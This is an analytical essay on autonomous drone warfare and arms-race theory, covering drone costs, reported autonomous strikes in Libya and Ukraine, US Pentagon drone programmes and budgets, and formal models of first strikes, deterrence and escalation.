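Cheap drones can still make an expensive force, because an army has to keep replacing them. Ukraine set aside $2.6 billion for small drones in 2025, all of which would be gone by the following year. The same money would have bought about 30 F-35s, most of which would still be in service. Buying drones at that rate for 30 years, about as long as an air force can expect to fly an F-35, would cost $78 billion, enough for more than 900 of the jets. This comparison leaves out the cost of flying and maintaining a jet,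 which over its lifetime is more than the purchase price.

But Ukraine's small drones are a modest part of the war's cost. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated Ukraine's military spending in 2024 at $64.7 billion, or 34% of the country's output. The small drones planned for 2025 would cost about 4% of that sum, or less than 1.5% of output.

In peacetime the cost would be much lower because drones aren't being used up in fighting. Suppose Arvia keeps a million small drones at $600 each and replaces half of them every year, because batteries age and Belmar learns to jam the radios. That costs $300 million a year, or roughly 0.15% of Arvia's income if its economy is about the size of Ukraine's. This is far below the level at which the cost of staying armed in peacetime could make war look attractive.

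This weakens the claim about economic drain, which assumes that a state is already paying the costs before the war and hopes that war will end them. Most of the cost of constantly replacing drones begins with the fighting, so it gives a government a reason to stay at peace.

Cheap drones could still make peace expensive indirectly. An attacker can choose where to send them, while a defender may have to protect every airfield, port and power station. States may also buy drones while still paying for their older weapons, and Huntington granted that a race in new kinds of weapon becomes expensive when states do this. The US Senate's spending bill for 2027 suggests that the US may do so. According to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, the bill provides $11.1 billion to buy, upgrade and maintain F-35s and $32 billion for additional interceptors, but only $1.9 billion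 for a group of new munitions that includes low-cost cruise missiles.

Falling prices can also increase spending if buyers order enough extra units. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to order small attack drones in four rounds, starting with 30,000 at about $5,000 each and ending with 150,000 at about $2,300. The cost of a round would rise from $150 million to $345 million, even though the price per drone would fall by more than half. The last round would still be only about 0.03% of a trillion-dollar defence budget.

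### How much autonomy is in use?

Both armies in Ukraine use AI on a large scale in the last stage of an attack. A pilot picks out a vehicle, and the drone's software then follows it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Under the American definition, such a drone is only semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. Reports of weapons that choose their own targets are rare, and each is open to some doubt.

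The oldest case comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters there in 2020. It said that users had programmed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, to attack without a data link to an operator. But the panel did not make clear whether any Kargu-2 had picked its own target or killed anybody. The manufacturer said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button.

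Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes another case, based on an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. By his account, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their links to their operators around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this, and a drone developer has an interest in making drones sound impressive.

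The best-documented case is an attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. A Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station and exploded, killing three civilians. Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators told Kramer, a New York Times reporter, that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software was meant to choose the exact target on arrival, most likely propane tanks.

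Meduza's *NYT* (2026) cites as evidence that the drone was one of about six flying together, none of them sending radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The onboard computer is stronger evidence, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The computer's data was unencrypted, and investigators said they found pictures of the terrain along the route and code for recognising certain kinds of target.

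This evidence comes from one side in a war. The New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, but its reporters photographed computers from two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the attack the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians.

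News reports called the drone "fully autonomous", but it may not have counted as autonomous under the American directive. The propane tanks at one petrol station are much like a group of targets that a person has already chosen, such as a single formation of battle tanks. A drone that searched a whole city for propane tanks would clearly be autonomous, though it could probably use the same computer and recognition software. The two drones would differ mainly in how large an area their operators told them to search.

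Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine does not officially field weapons that choose their own targets. But Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has said Ukrainian forces were testing some in Crimea. So by late 2026 both sides were probably testing such weapons in combat, though human pilots still did most of the killing.

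### What happened to Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within two years, mainly to deter China. After two years, it had reportedly delivered hundreds. Defense One (2026) attributes the shortfall to criticism in Congress, unsteady funding and the lack of a permanent home in the Pentagon. In late 2025 officials dissolved Replicator and handed its work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

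DAWG received $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that the Trump administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, an increase of 24,070%. That percentage is misleading because the request includes work that other offices had been paying for. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it brings together "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance.

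The administration also put $53.6 billion of the request into a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Congress never passed it, and after the Democrats' gains in the November 2026 elections, it was unlikely to pass, according to *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026). DAWG may therefore get only the $1 billion in the regular budget. That would be more than four times what it received for 2026, but less than 2% of what the administration requested.

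Drones could still get more money. The Senate's bill moves nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-off money into the regular budget, and drones are one of the bill's priorities. Kristen Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reported that the Pentagon has also considered cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on drones. Huntington thought that races in new kinds of weapon need not strain a country because it can pay for them by giving up old weapons, as the Pentagon would be doing if it made these cuts.

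Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. It is due to start work in late 2027. The money to set it up was supposed to come from the same reconciliation bill, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

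### Does this count as an arms race?

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) makes the best-known argument that states are not in an AI arms race. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who works on military technology, applied Wallace's 1979 definition. It requires two or more states to be increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other and not for domestic reasons. Their policies must also be closely linked and their power roughly comparable. Wallace took growth of 4–5% a year after inflation as normal. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10% and may reach 20–25%.

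Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the power and policy conditions for an arms race, but that military AI did not meet the spending condition. One estimate put American spending on military AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Scharre concluded that the two countries were in a security dilemma but not an arms race.

However, the test concerns how fast spending grows, and 0.7% is only military AI's share of the budget. A small programme can double every year. The figure does show that military AI could not have been driving total spending, since doubling it would have raised the budget by less than 1%. This matters more for worries about economic drain than for worries about weapons, because a race in battleships or drones can be intense even when it takes up a small part of the budget.

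Scharre's figure is also out of date. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $58.5 billion for AI and for a system that links the commands of the different services, according to DefenseScoop. Comparing the two figures directly gives growth of about 42% a year since 2020, but they don't cover the same things, and Congress has not approved the later one. Even so, military AI spending is clearly no longer negligible.

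Total American spending is harder to judge because the administration has requested much more than Congress will probably approve. It asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027, 42% more than in 2026, according to DroneXL (2026), citing Bloomberg. That increase would easily pass Wallace's test. But in November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, expected the final sum to be closer to $1 trillion, according to Beinart (2026), in *Coons*. The 2026 total works out at about $1.06 trillion, so spending would be flat or slightly lower and would fail the test.

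Even if Congress had agreed to the whole increase, drones would explain only part of it. The $54.6 billion for DAWG is about an eighth of the extra money, and some of that $54.6 billion is old spending under a new name. Much of the rest of the increase was for shipbuilding, munitions and a missile shield. The total would also not be high by historical standards. The Senate committee's bill would bring defence spending to 3.22% of national output, well below the Cold War average, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

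China's official defence budget grew by about 7% every year from 2021 to 2025. SIPRI, which counts more than the official budget, estimated that military spending grew by 7.0% in China and 5.7% in the United States in 2024, after inflation. Both rates are above Wallace's normal range and below the level of an arms race.

Russia and its European neighbours look much more like states in an arms race. In 2024, according to SIPRI, military spending rose by 38% in Russia, 31% in Poland and 28% in Germany. But autonomous weapons are not the main cause. Russia is fighting a war, and its neighbours are buying tanks, aircraft and air defences because they fear Russia will attack them next.

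The condition that states react to each other is harder to check. Replicator was openly an answer to China. But when Marks explained in 2026 why a funding gap worried him, he cited Ukraine and the American campaign against Iran, not anything China had bought. Gray's doubt applies here too, since the Pentagon and its suppliers have their own reasons to want more drones.

Russia and Ukraine are clearly reacting to each other. Jamming led both sides to try drones that need no radio link, and Shahed attacks led Ukraine to build interceptors. Ukraine planned to triple its purchases of small drones in one year. If a race in numbers of weapons counts as an arms race, the two countries are certainly in one. But they were already at war when it began, so their case cannot show whether such a race leads to war.

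Total spending by the United States and China does not yet show an arms race. The American army wants to buy drones at seven to ten times its recent rate, which is abnormal growth, but nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether China is doing the same.

### Do other countries' wars drive the competition?

If the Pentagon learns from Ukraine, and China presumably does too, wars between other states may lead the great powers to arm faster. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang examined this in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026) to find out whether wars other than those between great powers deserve more attention as a source of catastrophe. These include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

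They describe several ways in which such a war could make a great-power war more likely. Great powers can get drawn in on opposite sides, and a series of small wars can damage trust between them. Most relevant here, a war also lets armies test AI weapons, the results spread to other countries, and rivals hurry to get what works. As evidence, they mention a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. Armies also have plenty of opportunity for testing, because 2024 had 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

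Kempkey and colleagues conclude that these wars are "likely to accelerate military AI competition", where "likely" means a probability of about 55–75% on the British intelligence scale they use. They stress that such judgements cover the direction of an effect, not its size, so the claim would hold whether the speed of arming rose by 1% or doubled. They think that whether the competition then makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

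They break the risk into steps, such as how often small wars occur, how often great powers join in and how often the result escalates. They then judge each step from published research and past cases. This is a sensible way to organise the question, but the answer is still expert judgement. The wars could also slow the competition by using up weapons. Drones that Russia fires at Ukraine do not go into a stockpile, and the Senate committee complained that American operations in 2026 had exposed how small the country's munitions stocks were.

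The demonstration effect fits the American case quite well. The administration asked for its huge increase after four years of drone warfare in Ukraine, though it had many other motives. Congress so far seems unwilling to fund the increase.

### How these weapons differ from battleships

Before 1914, governments could follow a naval race through newspapers and their diplomats' visits to foreign shipyards, and a battleship kept roughly the same guns and armour for most of its life. During the Cold War, the superpowers counted each other's missile silos from satellites. Governments sometimes miscounted, as Britain did in 1909, but ships and silos were the right things to count.

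Much of the capability of autonomous weapons lies in software. Scharre noted that AI systems cannot easily be counted the way ships or ballistic missiles can. At a public conference in 2026, Marks would not describe DAWG's programmes because all its systems are classified. Someone who counted every drone in a warehouse still might not know which could attack without a pilot. Ukrainian investigators in Zaporizhzhia could tell partly from the missing antennas, but they had wreckage to examine.

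Software can also quickly change what a force can do. Suppose Arvia has 100,000 attack drones and 2,000 trained pilots, each of whom can fly one drone at a time. Belmar has to worry about 2,000 drones at once. Then Arvia installs a program that lets the drones find targets on their own. Arvia has bought no new drones, but if it has enough people to launch them all, Belmar now has to worry about 100,000. Small Wars Journal points out that armies have always written rules for a weapon, bought it and then maintained it for decades, a system that never allowed for a weapon that gains new abilities from an update a week later.

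In Richardson's equations, fear of a sudden surge can make an arms race unstable if it leads each side to want a larger margin. A software update that multiplies a rival's usable force overnight is such a surge. A cautious government would respond to what its rival's drones might be able to do next month, a much larger and vaguer figure than a count of battleships.

The weapons also spread more easily, because export controls have trouble with parts that students buy for robotics projects. Nvidia's computer modules are one such part. The company does not sell them in Russia, but resellers offer them widely, and Nvidia says it cannot trace each one. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same type of module in a new Russian cruise missile. According to The Insider, the module's markings showed that it was made in March 2025, long after Western countries restricted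 such exports.

Even non-state groups can get drones. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. But they add that such groups have so far gained human skill from war zones, not AI. More participants would make a race harder to settle, since three states can keep arming without limit even when any two of them alone would stop.

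An army that copies the software still has to obtain motors, batteries and explosives, install a computer in each drone, and train people to launch and repair them. Marks described a unit in Alabama that was using six to eight drone systems, each requiring its own skills. The software may also work badly. The drone in Zaporizhzhia reached the right neighbourhood and then flew into a building.

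## Do faster weapons reward the side that strikes first?

Arvia's software update should worry Belmar most if launching first gives a side an advantage. That depends largely on how many enemy weapons each attacking weapon destroys. Suppose Arvia and Belmar each have 100 weapons, and Arvia fires 50 of them at Belmar's weapons without warning. If each one destroys 0.6 weapons on average before Belmar can reply, Belmar loses 30 and keeps 70, while Arvia has 50 left and is now the weaker side. If each one destroys 1.6 weapons, Belmar loses 80 and keeps 20 against Arvia's 50.

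The crossing point is one for one. If each weapon destroys exactly one enemy weapon, the two sides stay equal however many Arvia fires.

This rule applies to weapons that work only once, such as missiles and one-way drones, but bombers can come back. If 45 of 50 aircraft return from a raid, Arvia has lost only five, so it comes out ahead if the raid destroys more than five of Belmar's. The crossing point is then one enemy aircraft destroyed for every ten sent. By this measure, one-way drones are rather poor first-strike weapons, although their low price partly makes up for this.

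### What moves the crossing point

A missile aimed at a silo that holds one missile can destroy at most one, and some will miss, so each attacking missile destroys fewer than one on average. An attacker can do better only if the victim keeps several weapons in the same place. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (1974), Brito and Intriligator multiply the chance of destroying a missile site by the number of warheads in it. With a 60% chance and ten warheads in the silo, each attacking warhead destroys six on average. This is why missiles with several warheads increased the fear of a first strike during the Cold War.

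The same calculation applies to drones in storage. Suppose 30% of attacking drones destroy the store they are aimed at, a rate near the middle of the range estimated for small drones in Ukraine.

| Drones in each store | Drones destroyed per attacking drone | The same, if half the stores are empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 15 | 7.5 |

So a drone force isn't safe just because its drones are cheap. A million drones in 20,000 sheds are a good target for an enemy that knows where the sheds are. Keeping five drones in each shed and leaving half the sheds empty moves the attacker from above the crossing point to below it. Hiding the sheds works even better, because the attacker can destroy only the ones it knows about.

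Large numbers help the attacker when they overwhelm a defence. If an air base can shoot down 40 drones in one raid and 50 arrive, 10 get through. If 100 arrive, 60 get through, so doubling the size of the raid multiplies the number that get through by six. The side that strikes first can send all its drones at once. The victim can reply only with those it has left, which may be too few to overwhelm the attacker's defences.

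Speed matters because hitting an empty launcher destroys no missiles. Brito and Intriligator's model includes a delay between launch and impact, during which the victim can fire. Suppose Arvia's 50 missiles would destroy 80 of Belmar's, but Belmar sees them coming and launches half its force in time. Arvia can't tell which launchers are empty, so half of its hits are on empty ones. It destroys 40 missiles, or 0.8 for each one it fired, which puts it back below the crossing point.

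Faster weapons leave the victim less time to respond. The victim can recover some of that time by using software that decides faster, at the risk of responding to a false alarm. But most attack drones fly quite slowly. A Shahed-type drone, at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, needs almost three hours to fly 500 kilometres, which a ballistic missile covers in minutes. Autonomous drones are fast mainly at picking targets, so they are most useful for a surprise attack when they start close to the target or when nobody notices them coming.

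### Intriligator and Brito's missile war

One salvo is a very short war. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito, both economists, described how a longer exchange of missiles would unfold. Let M₁ be the number of missiles Arvia has left and N₁ its casualties so far. Then

dM₁/dt = −α₁M₁ − α₂β₂M₂f₂

dN₁/dt = α₂(1 − β₂)M₂v₂

The rate of fire α is the share of its missiles that a country launches per minute, and M₂ is Belmar's stock. Belmar aims a fraction β₂ of its missiles at Arvia's missiles and the rest at Arvia's cities. Each missile aimed at missiles destroys f₂ of them, and each one aimed at a city causes v₂ casualties. Arvia's stock shrinks as it fires missiles and as Belmar destroys them. Another pair of equations, with the subscripts swapped, describes Belmar.

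For example, if Belmar has 100 missiles and launches 10% of them a minute, it fires about ten in the first minute. If it aims them all at Arvia's missiles and f₂ is 0.6, Arvia loses about six missiles in that minute, on top of those it fires itself. If Belmar aims half at cities instead, Arvia loses about three missiles and suffers casualties from the other five.

In the model, the best strategy is to fire at enemy missiles first, as fast as possible, and later switch to cities or hold fire. Destroying a missile early prevents the enemy from using it. Later, more silos are probably empty, so attacking them achieves less, while threatening cities may still help end the war on good terms.

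The number f comes from the salvo calculation, and α determines how much of its force an attacker can fire before the victim responds. These two numbers, plus two assumptions about how much retaliation a government will accept, are enough to draw a simplified version of Intriligator and Brito's diagram. Arvia's missiles go on one axis and Belmar's on the other, so each point is a pair of arsenals. Suppose an attacker can fire half its missiles before the victim replies. Suppose also that a government will consider attacking if it expects at most 10 missiles in return, and will rule it out if it expects 40 or more. Kugler and Zagare (1990) explain in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* that a government in the grey area between these levels is not inclined to attack but is not deterred either.

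When the two arsenals are equal, the regions are as follows.

| Missiles destroyed per missile fired | Either side might attack | Each side deters the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | up to 14 missiles each | 58 or more each |
| 1.6 | up to 50 each | 200 or more each |
| 2 or more | any number | never |

The region where either side might attack is the most dangerous. Arvia knows that Belmar could attack it with acceptable losses, and Belmar knows the same about Arvia, so both have a reason to strike first. Kugler and Zagare call this region "forced preemption".

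The region of mutual deterrence is shaped like a cone that widens as the arsenals grow. If f is 0.6 and Belmar has 100 missiles, both sides deter each other when Arvia has 70 to 200. If Belmar has 500, the range is 190 to about 1,530. With large arsenals, mutual deterrence can therefore hold even when the two sides are quite unequal, which is one argument for having far more missiles than retaliation seems to require.

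Outside the cone, one side may deter the other without being deterred itself. Suppose Arvia has 150 missiles and Belmar has 50. Arvia could fire 75, destroy 45 of Belmar's and face only five in return, so Belmar would have to rely on Arvia choosing not to attack. If Belmar attacked first, Arvia would still have 135.

The threshold of 40 is invented, but governments have had to pick real ones. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, wanted enough weapons to survive a surprise Soviet attack and then destroy 50% of Soviet industry and 20–25% of the population. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* calls the assumptions behind these figures arbitrary.

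### More missiles or better ones?

Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, concluded that an arms race can lead to peace as well as to war, depending on where it starts and ends, and that disarmament can lead to war. In the top row of the table, a race from 10 missiles each to 100 takes Arvia and Belmar from a situation in which either might attack to one in which neither would. If they later disarm together, they have to pass back through the range in which either might attack.

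Intriligator and Brito found that a race in quality, by contrast, can make a crisis less stable. In the example, if both sides keep 100 missiles but improve them until each destroys 1.6 enemy missiles instead of 0.6, the number that survives a first strike falls from 70 to 20. That is too few for mutual deterrence, which the two sides could restore by building up to 200 missiles each. But if faster launching then lets an attacker fire 70% of its missiles before the reply, it destroys 1.12 missiles for every one it owns. The victim would then have nothing left to retaliate with, however large the two sides' equal arsenals were.

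A calculation much like Richardson's applies here. Each missile that Belmar adds lets it destroy some number of Arvia's, and Arvia must add that many to keep its ability to retaliate. If that number is 0.8, each round of additions is smaller than the last and the two sides can reach safety. If it is 1.12, each round is larger and a race for security never ends. Faster weapons could therefore make both the arms race and the crisis unstable.

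A stable arms race isn't necessarily safe either. Brito and Intriligator proved in 1974 that arms levels settle down if each government reacts only to current conditions, but they may not if each predicts its rival's future arsenal from recent growth. The proof doesn't guarantee that the levels settle inside the cone.

### Mayer's alternatives

In *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986), Thomas Mayer showed that these results depend on questionable assumptions about when governments would attack or hold back, and about what a nuclear war would be like. Mayer developed two sets of alternative models. In most of them, an arms race is unlikely to produce a stable peace, and in at least one, mutual deterrence may be impossible at any level of arms.

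Small changes to the example can have the same effect. Suppose governments attack whenever they would end up with more missiles than their victim, however many the victim could fire back. With 200 missiles each and an f of 1.6, the attacker would have 100 left and the victim 40. Those 40 missiles prevent the attack in Intriligator and Brito's model, but not under this rule. Building more doesn't help, because the attacker would end up ahead by the same ratio if each side started with 2,000.

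Or suppose governments still fear 40 missiles, but an attacker can fire its whole force before the victim responds. If f is 0.6, arsenals of 100 each are enough for deterrence, but if f is 1.6, no arsenal is large enough. So the argument that more missiles bring peace holds only if governments care about the absolute damage they would suffer and more missiles survive a first strike as arsenals grow.

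Intriligator and Brito (1986) replied in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*. They agreed that a theoretical model's results depend entirely on its assumptions and that some of Mayer's were the exact opposite of theirs, with the regions of attack and deterrence reversed. But they thought Mayer's models still supported their main point, presumably that an arms race can lead to either war or peace. That point is true, but it is much weaker than the claim that building more missiles makes war less likely.

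The two sides were closer on disarmament. Mayer accepted that nearly complete disarmament is hazardous if security rests on the ability to retaliate, but found that mutual cuts to moderate levels would not raise the chance of war and might lower it. Even in the original model, with an f of 0.6, Arvia and Belmar could cut from 1,000 missiles each to 60 and still deter each other. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, which models rivals who can rearm, finds that long periods of disarmed peace are rare, even when states coordinate on the best outcome available to them. *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988) argues that the absence of an arms race can sometimes bring on violence.

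History only modestly supports Intriligator and Brito's model. They estimated that the superpowers reached the cone in about 1974. Before that, there had been a period when neither could deter the other and one when only the stronger could. There was no nuclear war in either period, and they suggested this was because the United States was satisfied with the world as it was and had no wish to attack. But Kugler and Zagare think the model can offer no better explanation than luck for why the Soviet Union did not attack China in the 1960s, when the two were bitter enemies and China had only begun to build nuclear weapons.

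### When the reply is not nuclear

The cone exists because retaliation would cause unacceptable damage. Forty nuclear missiles could destroy most of a country's large cities, whereas Ukraine fired almost 800 drones at Russia in one salvo in August 2026 and the war went on. If no plausible number of drones could cause unacceptable damage, drones cannot deter in the way Intriligator and Brito describe. A government would then compare the two sides' strength after a first strike, and the one-for-one rule would matter much more.

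Frank Zagare, a political scientist and Kugler's co-author, notes that in this kind of theory equal arsenals keep the peace only if war is costly enough. Peace may fail when the costs are low, or when leaders believe they are. Even high costs don't guarantee peace. Zagare and Kilgour point out in *Perfect Deterrence* (2000) that just before the First World War, Norman Angell was already arguing that war had become too expensive to make sense.

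A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes it easy to compare nuclear retaliation with something milder. Let V be what a government gains if a first strike disarms its rival, π the chance that it does, and D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. Leaving out the cost of the strike itself, attacking pays when

V > (1 − π)D / π

If a failed strike would bring nuclear retaliation that does 1,000 units of damage, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile only if success would gain more than 111 units. If the retaliation would come from drones and do 20 units of damage, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile for any gain above 20. The second strike is more tempting, even though it is less likely to succeed, because the retaliation would do much less damage.

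The formula also leaves out the risk of being attacked while waiting. Suppose the gain from a drone attack would be only 10. With an even chance of success, attacking then brings an average loss of 5, so a government that feels safe will wait. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will attack first and do damage worth 20, waiting brings an average loss of 6, and attacking becomes the smaller loss. War can therefore start even if neither government wants anything from it, as long as each believes that the other may be making the same calculation.

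Many countries that buy autonomous weapons also have nuclear weapons or allies that do, so a drone war between them would carry a nuclear risk. In Peter Schram's model in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, conventional forces affect both who is likely to win a war and how long it is likely to last, and a longer war leaves more time for an accident. Schram finds that deterrence may require larger conventional forces than it would without the nuclear risk.

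### Stocks, factories and third countries

In Intriligator and Brito's model, governments know how many missiles each side has and how many enemy missiles each one would destroy. Autonomous drones are harder to count, and a government may not know how well its own drones would perform against defences they have never faced. That uncertainty will deter a cautious government from attacking, but one that trusts its software too much may think it is well above the crossing point when it is below it.

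The model also gives each side a fixed stock of weapons and no factories. A state that loses half its nuclear missiles can't replace them during the war, but it can replace small drones quickly. Ukraine planned to buy about 12,000 of them a day in 2025. At that rate, a state that lost 100,000 drones in a first strike could replace them in a little over a week. An attacker would do better to hit factories, power stations and stores of parts, but that is a larger and slower job unless production is concentrated in a few places or hasn't yet reached wartime levels.

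In the 1987 version of their article, Intriligator and Brito describe their subject as a nuclear race in a world with two nuclear powers. A third country can change the result. Suppose Arvia, Belmar and a third country, Corland, each have 200 weapons, with an f of 1.6 and half of each arsenal available for a surprise attack. An attack by one neighbour destroys 160 of the victim's weapons and leaves 40. An attack by both leaves none, and the victim would still lose everything if all three countries added weapons equally.

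But a third country can also discourage a first strike. If Arvia attacks Belmar alone, it is left with 100 weapons next to a Corland that still has 200. Cheap weapons would bring more countries into such calculations, and it is hard to say in general whether that makes attacks more likely or less. (Intriligator and Brito argued in 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons could, under some conditions, make nuclear war less likely. That argument relies on each new owner being able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.)

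### Could a swarm disarm its victim?

Faster weapons could reward striking first if they let the attacker destroy hidden forces before they move away. Suppose a satellite spots a missile launcher on a lorry, which then drives off at 30 kilometres an hour. After 20 minutes it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After two hours the area is 36 times as large. A hundred drones already nearby might search the smaller area, about three square kilometres each, before the lorry got much further. They could attack as soon as one of them recognised it. If every sighting has to wait for a busy analyst, the lorry may well escape.

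Drones that could find mobile missile launchers would alarm countries that rely on moving their missiles. Even if the drones found only most of the launchers, the attacker might expect retaliation it could bear if air defences stopped many of the remaining missiles. In a crisis, the country that owned the launchers would then have a reason to use them before they were destroyed.

The opposite argument is that autonomy makes striking first less rewarding, because it leaves an attacker with too many targets. Today, a surprise attack could aim at drone pilots and command posts. Suppose Belmar has 100,000 drones and 2,000 pilots in 100 buildings. If Arvia destroyed those buildings, nearly all the drones would be useless. But if the drones can find targets without pilots, Arvia has to find the drones, and Belmar may have spread them over thousands of garages and farm buildings. Belmar can wait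 rather than strike first, because enough drones would survive an attack for it to hit back.

Both cases may be true of the same weapons. Belmar's drones could be almost impossible to destroy in a first strike while still threatening Arvia's airfields, ports and missile launchers. A first strike gains little if both countries own only scattered drones, but if they also keep expensive forces in a few known places, each can still gain a lot by destroying the other's first. The transition from concentrated forces to scattered drones could therefore be riskier than the period after it.

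### What recent wars show about attack and defence

Researchers often ask whether drones favour attack or defence, but they don't always mean the same thing. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found that writers use "offense-defense balance" to refer to the likelihood of an attack, the damage it does, and how difficult or efficient it is, and casts doubt on the usefulness of one overall verdict. The paper is about computer attacks, but the same problem arises with drones in Ukraine, which have made it harder to take ground and easier to do damage far behind the front.

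On the ground, the defender seems to have the advantage. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, describes a Ukrainian plan for a "kill zone" 10–15 kilometres deep, in which drones would eliminate all enemy activity. According to the Kyiv Independent (2026), small drones now cause around 80% of casualties, and Russian advances have largely stalled in 2026. Both armies use the same drones to attack and to defend, so the advantage comes from the situation more than the weapon. Advancing soldiers have to leave cover, which makes them easier for drones to find.

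Once Ukraine had begun long-range drone attacks on Russian refineries and warships, Marginal Revolution's *Do current trends in drone technology favor offense or defense?* (2024) questioned the early view that drones favoured defence because Ukraine was defending itself with them. It suggested that their main effect was to make fixed assets more vulnerable. Marcel Plichta's RUSI Journal study of Ukraine's one-way attack drones from June 2022 to January 2025 found that they did Russia severe harm even though air defences could shoot them down. Re: Russia's *Missile-Financial Balance* (2025) reported that Russia's combined missile and drone attacks on Ukraine generally cost far less than the systems needed to stop them, and that Ukraine's air defences had become noticeably less effective. Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones may since have narrowed the cost gap for drone attacks.

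Ballistic missiles are much faster than drones and remain a problem for defenders. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026) estimates that Russia could fire up to 840 of them at Ukraine in 2026. If Ukraine intercepted only 10.2%, 754 would get through. For destroying an air base before anyone can react, these missiles are still better than most drones, and they don't need to be autonomous.

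Nearly all of this evidence concerns drones with human pilots or fixed routes, so we can learn little from it about autonomy itself. The clearest effect of autonomy so far is that it defeats jamming, and Wong (2026), a researcher in Singapore, doubts that electronic defences will keep up. Resisting jamming helps an attacker whose enemy relies on it, but it equally helps a defender whose drones the enemy has been jamming. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) suggests a rough way to tell whether a weapon is meant for attack or defence. Weapons fixed in one place usually defend it, whereas attacking generally requires movement. Most drones move, so the test is little help in classifying them.

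In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) modelled two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, since they can then keep the peace with few weapons. As the attacker's advantage grows, they become worse off and then better off again, so they do worst in the middle of the range. It isn't clear that a war with strong defences on the ground and weak ones in the air counts as the middle, but the result is a reason not to assume that a balanced technology is safe.

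The fighting in Ukraine is also a poor test of a first strike, because both armies have been on alert for years. Two surprise attacks in June 2025 are more informative. On 1 June, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, while Ukraine claimed 41 hits. By the American count, Ukraine destroyed less than one aircraft for every ten drones. But Russia no longer builds several of the bomber types it lost, and each drone cost at most a few thousand dollars. The one-for-one rule assumes that the weapons on both sides are worth about the same, so it doesn't fit this attack.

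On 13 June, Israel began a war with Iran by attacking its air defences, missile launchers and commanders. Israeli officials said that some of the attacks used drones that agents had smuggled into Iran. The strike gave Israel control of the air over much of Iran within days, but it did not disarm Iran, which fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel over the next 12 days. Israel's defences stopped most of them. Israel could withstand Iran's reply, but a first strike that left a nuclear power with hundreds of missiles would have been a disaster for the attacker.

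## Could machine-speed fighting escalate a crisis against everyone's wishes?

Ukraine and Israel both decided to attack in June 2025, but autonomous weapons might start a battle that no government ordered and enlarge it before anyone could call it off. Altmann and Sauer explain how this could happen in a severe crisis, when two rivals move swarms of armed drones close to each other. At short range the software has a split second to respond to signs of an attack, so people can supervise only in general terms. Neither side can test its programs against the other's beforehand. Commanders on both sides expect to lose if they wait for human approval and their rival doesn't, so they give the machines more authority.

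Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, described that last pressure in 2016. He said the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber warfare. But he conceded that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

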